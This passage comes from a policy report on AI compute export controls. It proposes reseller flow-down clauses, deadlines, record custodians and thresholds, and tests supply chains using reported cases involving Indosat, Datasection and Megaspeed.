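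Marketplaces can hide the supplier as well as the buyer. Nanos, Nishball and Patel write in *Vast.ai* that the marketplace's users can generally see a provider's location but not its identity. A user might be unable to tell an investigator whose machines it had rented. Marketplaces should therefore record the provider of every rental and disclose it to the authorities on request.

### Flow-down clauses

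A flow-down clause obliges a buyer to impose the same obligations on anyone it sells to. Contracts today often use a weaker provision that makes the customer responsible for the people it gives access to. Equinix treats a breach by any user as a breach by its customer, and CoreWeave makes customers responsible for violations by their end users. The supplier can then act against its direct customer, but the end user may never have agreed to any terms. When CoreWeave authorises a reseller, its standard terms apply with "customer" replaced by "reseller".

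A flow-down clause must also require its own repetition, or it will stop after one sale. A short version could read:

> The Buyer may give another company direct access to the servers only with the Supplier's written consent. Before that access begins, the Buyer must identify the company and its beneficial owners. The Buyer must answer the Supplier's questions about the company by the legal deadline. The Buyer must include this whole clause in its contract with the company, and that contract must allow the Supplier to enforce it.

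Without the last sentence, the first reseller could identify the second and do nothing more. The lessor needs the right of enforcement because it has no contract with the second reseller. In some countries the law may not let an outsider enforce a contract, and the lessor would then have to sign with the second reseller directly.

The signed certificate in the AI Diffusion Rule has some useful wording. Under one of the rule's exceptions, a chip owner had to promise not to rent out its chips for training certain advanced models for companies based outside a list of approved countries, unless BIS agreed. But each owner signed only once, so it could have forgotten the promise when it took on later customers, and its cloud customers did not have to sign anything.

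The lessor should ask for the contract between the last reseller and the end user, where a missing clause is easy to find. The first reseller's contract will nearly always contain the clause, because the lessor wrote it.

### Relying on another company's check

If the second reseller has properly identified a developer, the first reseller and the lessor should not have to start again. But they should be able to rely on the check only under certain conditions:

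- The two companies have agreed in writing who checks what.
- The company that relies on the check can obtain the identity file at once for any user above the size limit.
- It remains responsible for its own duty if the file turns out to be wrong, as a bank does under FATF's rules.
- The company that made the check saw the evidence itself and did not rely on a third company.
- The customer does not own or control the company that checked it.

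The fourth condition prevents a chain in which each company says the next is responsible and none has met the customer. The fifth covers a developer that sets up its own reseller. Lessors would need to compare resellers' owners with end users' owners, which is another reason to collect ownership information for both.

When reliance on another company's checks fails, several companies hold the same scans with the same date, and none can name the employee who examined the originals. An auditor could detect this by comparing a few files from different companies in the same chain.

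### Deadlines for answering an upstream request

A lessor that notices something odd has to ask the reseller about it, and the chips keep running while the lessor waits for an answer. If 20,000 H100s are working on an unlicensed run, they complete about 3% of 10^26 operations in five days and about 17% in 30 days.

Delays also add up along the chain. If each company has ten days to answer, a lessor whose request passes through two resellers to the developer may wait thirty days. A rule should therefore set one deadline for the whole chain, starting with the lessor's first request. One working day is reasonable for the name of a user above the size limit, because the name should already be on file. Five working days would give the user time to explain an unusual pattern of use.

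These periods are proposals, but companies in this business already accept short deadlines. OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to tell CoreWeave within 72 hours about security incidents that affect its systems. Equinix gives federal customers an hour to deal with equipment that threatens safety or interferes with other tenants.

If the answer does not come in time, the lessor should first refuse new capacity to that user and then suspend the servers in question. Cutting off the whole reseller would punish its other customers. If deadlines are too short, resellers will send whatever they have. A series of prompt answers that repeat the original application without explaining the change in use is a sign of this. Answers that always arrive on the last day with a request for more time suggest that the reseller never had the information.

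### Records of a failed reseller

A duty to keep records for two years achieves little if the company that must keep them closes after three months. A liquidator may have no money to maintain the files and may not know where they are. If a small neocloud stored them on its own servers in a colocation hall, the host might sell those servers along with the neocloud's other equipment.

Each time a reseller accepts or updates a customer above the size limit, it could deposit an encrypted copy of the customer's file with an independent custodian. This would be better than having the lessor hold a copy from the start, which most resellers would oppose. The custodian would release a file only if the reseller became insolvent or missed a deadline, or if a court or regulator ordered the release. The lessor would receive only the file relevant to its question.

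The custodian must be able to open the files without the reseller's help, or the deposit will be useless when the reseller disappears. A regulator can test this by asking for three randomly chosen files every few months. Empty folders, lost passwords or files older than the current rental would show that the deposit had failed. The custodian would attract thieves, which is a reason to exclude small customers' files and delete the rest after two years.

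Resellers could contribute to the custodian's cost in advance, in proportion to the chips they resell, since a bankrupt company will not pay its share.

### Small firms

A regulator can define a small firm by its revenue or by the computing power it sells. Revenue is easier to verify, because companies already report it for tax. But a reseller founded in January could sublet 20,000 H100s in March and still count as small, because it had no revenue the year before. A revenue limit also becomes looser when prices fall. At $2 per chip-hour, a company that only rents out chips and earns $13.3 million a year has about 758 H100s in constant use. At $1, it would have more than 1,500. A revenue limit would also impose the full duties on a telephone company with billions in revenue that rents out only 50 chips.

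Computing power is the better measure, provided the regulator counts what a company controls at one time. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small shipments allowed each recipient deliveries of 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. A company could have taken the full amount in December and again in January, ending up with about 3,400 within weeks. Separate companies under one owner could each have claimed the allowance, unless some other provision counted them together.

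A reseller could therefore keep simple records if it and its affiliates together control less than 12 million TPP. For each reservation, it would record a name, an email address, a payment method and a customer number. The customer number is still necessary because a large user might rent from many small resellers. Evasion would show up as a cluster of resellers just under the limit that share an address, directors or a bank account.

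Checks on small customers of large firms should also be simple. CoreWeave charges invoices below $20,000 to a card and requires a bank transfer for larger ones. At $2 per chip-hour, $20,000 a month pays for about 14 chips in constant use. A lessor could set a similar threshold for its first extra check, since a bank transfer gives it an account name to compare with the application. The name is weaker evidence if the bank has weak checks of its own.

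A shared checking service would reduce the cost for resellers that are above the limit but have few staff. If 50 such resellers, each with two large customers, shared the $500,000 specialist team described earlier, each check would cost $5,000. The team would also notice if an applicant tried to split an order among several of them.

A mistake by a shared service also affects every reseller that uses it. An applicant whose forged document passes the check once can open an account at any of them. Because the resellers are its clients, the service may hesitate to reject customers they want. Regulators should compare its rejection rate with that of companies that do their own checks, and test it with some false applications.

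A reseller could instead adopt its supplier's programme, as the 2024 draft allowed. In that draft, BIS asked whether small firms would find it harder to write their own, whether companies should be audited, and whether it should approve every programme itself. Approving one programme that many resellers use would take officials much less time than approving a different one for each.

A reseller that adopts its supplier's programme does not have to write one, but it still has to carry it out. A lessor with 40 large customers might have lawyers interview each one, but a reseller that signs up 500 customers a month cannot. The reseller may end up with a good manual that nobody follows. An auditor might find that the manual refers to departments the reseller does not have, or that customer files were completed the day before the visit. The supplier should therefore offer resellers a shorter version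 and train their staff. It should not decide which customers resellers may accept, because it may want those customers for itself.

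## Testing a supply chain for gaps

Chinese companies have reportedly rented advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia, sometimes through intermediaries. Journalists have traced three of these supply chains far enough to show who owned the chips and who probably used them. All three began before 19 November 2026, at a time when US export rules did not generally stop a foreign data centre from renting chips to a Chinese company.

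### INF Tech and Indosat

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation into how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, came to use chips in Jakarta. Nvidia sold its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to Aivres, a Californian server maker. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. The racks were at Indosat's Jakarta site as of October 2025.

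Indosat owned, housed and rented out the chips, and it knew who the user was. The Journal's sources said Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought the racks, and INF Tech signed the contract itself. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls, and Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received any chips.

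The doubts concern Aivres. According to PC Gamer, its parent is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023 over alleged military work. PC Gamer also reported that the chips had reached China, but Tom's Hardware reported that they stayed in Jakarta.

Even a perfect identity check would not have changed the outcome, because no rule barred INF Tech as a customer. The 2,304 chips total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. If INF Tech still uses them all, Indosat needs a US licence by 17 February 2027.

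### Tencent and Datasection

Datasection, which Webull describes as a former marketing-services company, owns Nvidia B200 chips and operates the data centre near Osaka, Japan, that houses them. Wccftech quoted a Financial Times report that one large customer had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for a significant part of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the deal told the newspaper that the customer was Tencent, the Chinese internet company, and that it dealt with Datasection through a third party.

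Reports of Tencent's role rely on unnamed sources. Datasection's chief executive told Barron's "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable. The reports described a gap in US export controls and did not allege a breach. The November rule covers indirect access to a cluster of this size, so using a third party no longer exempts the arrangement.

Tencent seems to have other suppliers. Patrizio (2026), in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*, described a five-year agreement for roughly 100,000 chips in Oracle's data centres across Southeast Asia. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) relayed another Financial Times report, which said Tencent will use 6,000 chips in Indonesia through the British company Nscale. If these reports are right, each supplier knows its own part of Tencent's capacity but has no official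 way to learn the rest.

### Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed is the most serious of the three cases because the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into whether it broke export controls (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026).

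Malaysia's trade ministry said Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imports its own servers and chips and runs them in rented data centres, according to Tan's *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that one host, DayOne, leased Speedmatrix 18 MW. That is enough for about 12,900 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

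The customer was probably the Chinese company Alibaba. *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes records of 110 internal contract approvals that Reuters reviewed. One entry, in dealings with Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, lists a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, or about $3.4 million per system. Indosat paid about $3.1 million for each of its racks, so these systems may also have been full racks, with about 44,000 chips in all.

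Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by YTL, another host. According to The Star's *YTL Power denies links to Nvidia controversy* (2026), YTL Power called reports linking it to the controversy "completely untrue" and denied that its sites had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers. A customer in China can use chips in Johor remotely, so a host could truthfully deny a physical transfer and still have housed chips that a Chinese company used.

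Two allegations against Megaspeed remain unproven: that it sent chips into China, and that it bought chips abroad on behalf of a Chinese company. The second could be unlawful even if the chips never entered China. *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a New York Times investigation reposted by World Trade Scanner, drew the same distinction and described serving Chinese customers remotely as "not necessarily illegal". The records that Reuters saw do not identify the end users or show any hardware reaching China.

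Commerce put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four related companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not assert that any had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex. Singapore found no basis to prosecute a former Megaspeed chief executive but is still investigating the company, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

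Warnings can pass slowly along a supply chain. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the month in which US and Singaporean officials inspected the company. On 24 November 2026, the day after the US listing, DayOne began telling its lenders that it would end Speedmatrix's contract. For about 17 months, Nvidia refused to deal with Megaspeed while Megaspeed's subsidiary, Speedmatrix, went on renting space for Nvidia's chips. The hosts could have read about the US inquiry in the press from October 2025, but no rule appears to have obliged Nvidia to tell them about its decision.

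### Four questions for each link

A drafter can look for similar gaps before a rule takes effect. The method is to draw the chain, mark every contract in it as a link, and ask of each one:

1. Who must identify the company or user downstream?
2. Who adds up everything that one end user rents?
3. Who can stop the service without cutting off unrelated customers?
4. If that company is abroad, insolvent or dishonest, who takes over?

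Each answer should name one company or agency. "The provider" is too vague if three companies in the chain are providers. An answer with two names is also a warning sign, since each company may leave the work to the other. Whoever is named must also be able to do what the rule requires. A rule requiring a colocation host to add up chip-hours would fail even if every answer named one company, because the host cannot see those hours.

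The Osaka chain did badly on this test when the reports appeared. Datasection could identify the third party, but US export rules did not require anyone to identify the third party's customer or to add Tencent's use in Japan to its use elsewhere. Datasection could also stop the service but had no legal reason to do so.

Speedmatrix's link with DayOne also had gaps. DayOne knew who its tenant was and could cut the power, but it had no duty to find out whom Speedmatrix served. The United States could put pressure on Speedmatrix only by threatening to stop its supply of chips, and the machines Speedmatrix already had would keep working.

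### How many chips a large run needs

To apply the second question, a drafter has to know what total to look for. If a developer achieves 40% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a good but realistic figure, one chip performs:

989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.42 × 10^19 operations a day

A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 2.93 million chip-days. Dividing by the length of the run gives the number of chips:

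2.93 million ÷ 90 days ≈ 32,500 chips

At the November rule's limit of 758 H100s, the same run would take about 3,860 days, or more than ten years.

These figures depend on how the developer trains the model. At the 34% utilisation assumed earlier, the run needs about 38,000 chips. If the developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast, it might need about 16,000. A lessor usually cannot see which number format its customer uses, so anyone writing a rule that converts chip-hours into operations should assume the faster format or accept that some runs will be twice as large as calculated.

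The threshold may also be too high. Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of the models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. A rule covering only runs above 10^26 would not have covered them. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would mean looking for about 3,250 H100s used for 90 days, an amount that more companies can supply and more customers rent for ordinary reasons. The limit of 758 chips would still flag a run of that size, because a customer who stayed below it would need more than a year to finish.

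### One end user, two resellers

The following chain is invented. A colocation host in Malaysia leases a hall to a lessor, which owns 40,000 H100s there. Reseller A, in Malaysia, and reseller B, in Dubai, each rent 16,500 of them. A developer that lacks the AI licence its country requires rents all 16,500 from each reseller for 90 days.

The 33,000 chips perform just over 10^26 operations in that time, so each reseller supplies about half the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, the developer pays about $143 million. The chips draw about 46 MW, but the host can tell from its meter only that the hall is busy, as the lessor said it would be.

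Suppose the developer gives both resellers its real name and both record it correctly. Whether anyone notices the combined total still depends on how the law divides the due-diligence duty.

| Division of the duty | Who must have the developer's name | Who could notice the total | Does the law make that company look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that runs the machines answers for everyone downstream | The lessor | The lessor | Yes |
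| Each supplier checks its direct customer | Each reseller | The lessor, if it asks both resellers for the user's name | No |
| The company that sells to the end user identifies it | Each reseller | The lessor, if it demands both files | No |
| Every company answers for what it should have known | Nobody in particular | The lessor, if it notices a warning sign | Perhaps, but a court would decide afterwards |

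Only the lessor could see the total under any of these arrangements. Under two of them, the run can go ahead unnoticed even if every company does its job properly. A shared customer number on both reservations would correct this.

A less honest developer would use a different subsidiary with each reseller, so the lessor would need to know the subsidiaries' beneficial owners to link them. Lessors normally keep different customers' servers on separate private networks, so for all 33,000 chips to work on one model at full speed, somebody has to ask the lessor to join reseller A's servers to reseller B's. That request might also alert the lessor, because two unrelated resellers have little reason to make it.

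The fourth question is what happens when one of these companies fails. If reseller B writes a false name in its file, the lessor still has the network request and its record of the chips. If reseller A goes bankrupt in the second month, a custodian's copy of the file would preserve the name. The lessor's failure would do more damage, because the host would have a hall full of chips and no record of who had used them. The lessor should therefore deposit its assignment log with the custodian too. The 33,000 chips fill only 4,125 eight-chip servers, so a copy of the log would cost very little to store.

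If the two resellers had rented from different lessors, no company in the chain could have seen the total. The developer would have had to train one model on two separate clusters, which is difficult but now possible.

### Training across several sites

Large training runs work best on one fast network. Each chip works on part of the data, and the machines have to combine their results after each step before any of them starts the next.

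Suppose machines at two sites exchange two bytes for each of a model's trillion parameters, or weights. Each exchange is 2 terabytes and takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If the computation in each step takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle 94% of the time. Inside a cluster, a single eight-chip H100 server typically has dedicated bandwidth 32 times that of the link.

A company with a good enough private network can avoid this problem. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, according to its 2023 technical report on the model. Google operated all of those sites, so it could still see the total.

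Methods that reduce the number of exchanges are harder for regulators to deal with, because they can work over ordinary connections between different companies' sites. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let eight groups of machines train separately and combined their results only every 500 steps or so. On small language models, this worked as well as ordinary training, with about 500 times less communication. In the example above, 500 steps take 5,000 seconds, so a 160-second exchange would add only about 3% to the training time.

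In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines from 30 independent providers across three continents. The model was trained on a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. The run used at most 112 H100s at once. It shows that a developer can train one model on many owners' machines, but it is weak evidence about a run with 32,500 chips, where failures and delays are much harder to manage.

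Reinforcement learning makes it easier to spread a training run across several providers. The machines that produce answers for the model to learn from don't have to exchange results at every step and need only an occasional updated copy of the model. A developer could keep the central part of the training on one cluster and rent the other machines from several lessors. The main cluster's operator would still see more of the run than any other company, but its total for the computing used could be far too low.

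### Repairing the gaps

Only a regulator can total an end user's chip-hours across lessors. It could require each lessor to submit a monthly list of end users above the size limit, with their customer numbers and chip-hours. If all 209 providers that Nanos and colleagues tracked each spent two working days a month on this, at the $118 an hour that Commerce assumed in 2024, the lists would cost about $4.7 million a year, or about 3% of the rent for the hypothetical run. The regulator would also hold a record of every large AI project in its jurisdiction, which spies and competitors would like to steal. It would need lists from several countries to see all of Tencent's reported capacity, and their governments might not agree to share them.

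A foreign reseller may be able to avoid fines, but a lessor can demand a deposit before it hands over any chips. In the invented chain, Reseller B collects about $71 million. On the earlier assumptions of a 10% profit and a one-in-four chance of discovery, the deal stops being worthwhile once B risks losing about $28.5 million, or 36 days' rent. Borrowing that amount at 8% for 90 days would cost about $560,000, less than 1% of the contract. A large reseller could manage that, but a new one might not find a lender, so the deposit should apply only to users above the size limit.

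The lessor also has to know which companies belong to the same group. Cheong and Liang (2026) reported in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* that Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to its 2024 accounts. Such groups can confuse even officials. The United States listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry replied that its investment agency had no record of the company there. Tan describes it as an Indonesian subsidiary. A host or lessor that searched only for company names from its own country could have missed it. Searching for the whole group takes longer, but the lessor can do it once and share the result with its resellers.

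A visit is another cheap check. Liang reports that the registered address of Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, housed an interior design firm. This is only a weak sign of trouble, because many holding companies have no office, but it would have been a good reason to ask who ran the business.

Changes of use are harder to detect because the customer's name and the number of chips may stay the same. A rule could require customers to report a new purpose or owner before the change, and require lessors to compare each large customer's network pattern with its declared purpose every month. A lessor with 50 large customers would make 600 comparisons a year. If 5% of them raised a false alarm, it would have 30 to investigate. At two days of staff time each, the investigations would cost about $57,000 a year. Suspending an innocent customer would also harm that customer, so the lessor should ask the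 customer about an alarm before suspending it.

Tenants that own their chips leave the widest gap, because they have no lessor. The US guidance of May 2026 arose from concern that a Chinese company's subsidiary might have bought chips directly and placed them in a rented hall abroad, and it confirmed that such purchases needed a licence. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a source in the chip trade told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had been sold this way in about a year. That is one unnamed person's estimate, but even a tenth of that number could supply a large training run.

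The host is the only other company that can see such a tenant. It could report any tenant that draws more than one megawatt, about the power that 758 H100s need. The regulator would then require the tenant to declare whether it uses the chips itself or rents them out, and to keep the same log that a lessor keeps. Inspectors could compare the serial numbers on the chips in the hall with the chip maker's sales records.

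According to Tan, Malaysia had 55 data centres operating in November 2026. If four inspectors spent a week at each one every year, at the same $118 an hour, the visits would cost about $1 million. Malaysian officials already make verification visits to the data centres that Speedmatrix occupies. Inspectors can confirm on a visit that the chips are still in the building, but a customer who uses them from another country leaves no physical trace there, so the inspectors would also need the tenant's log.
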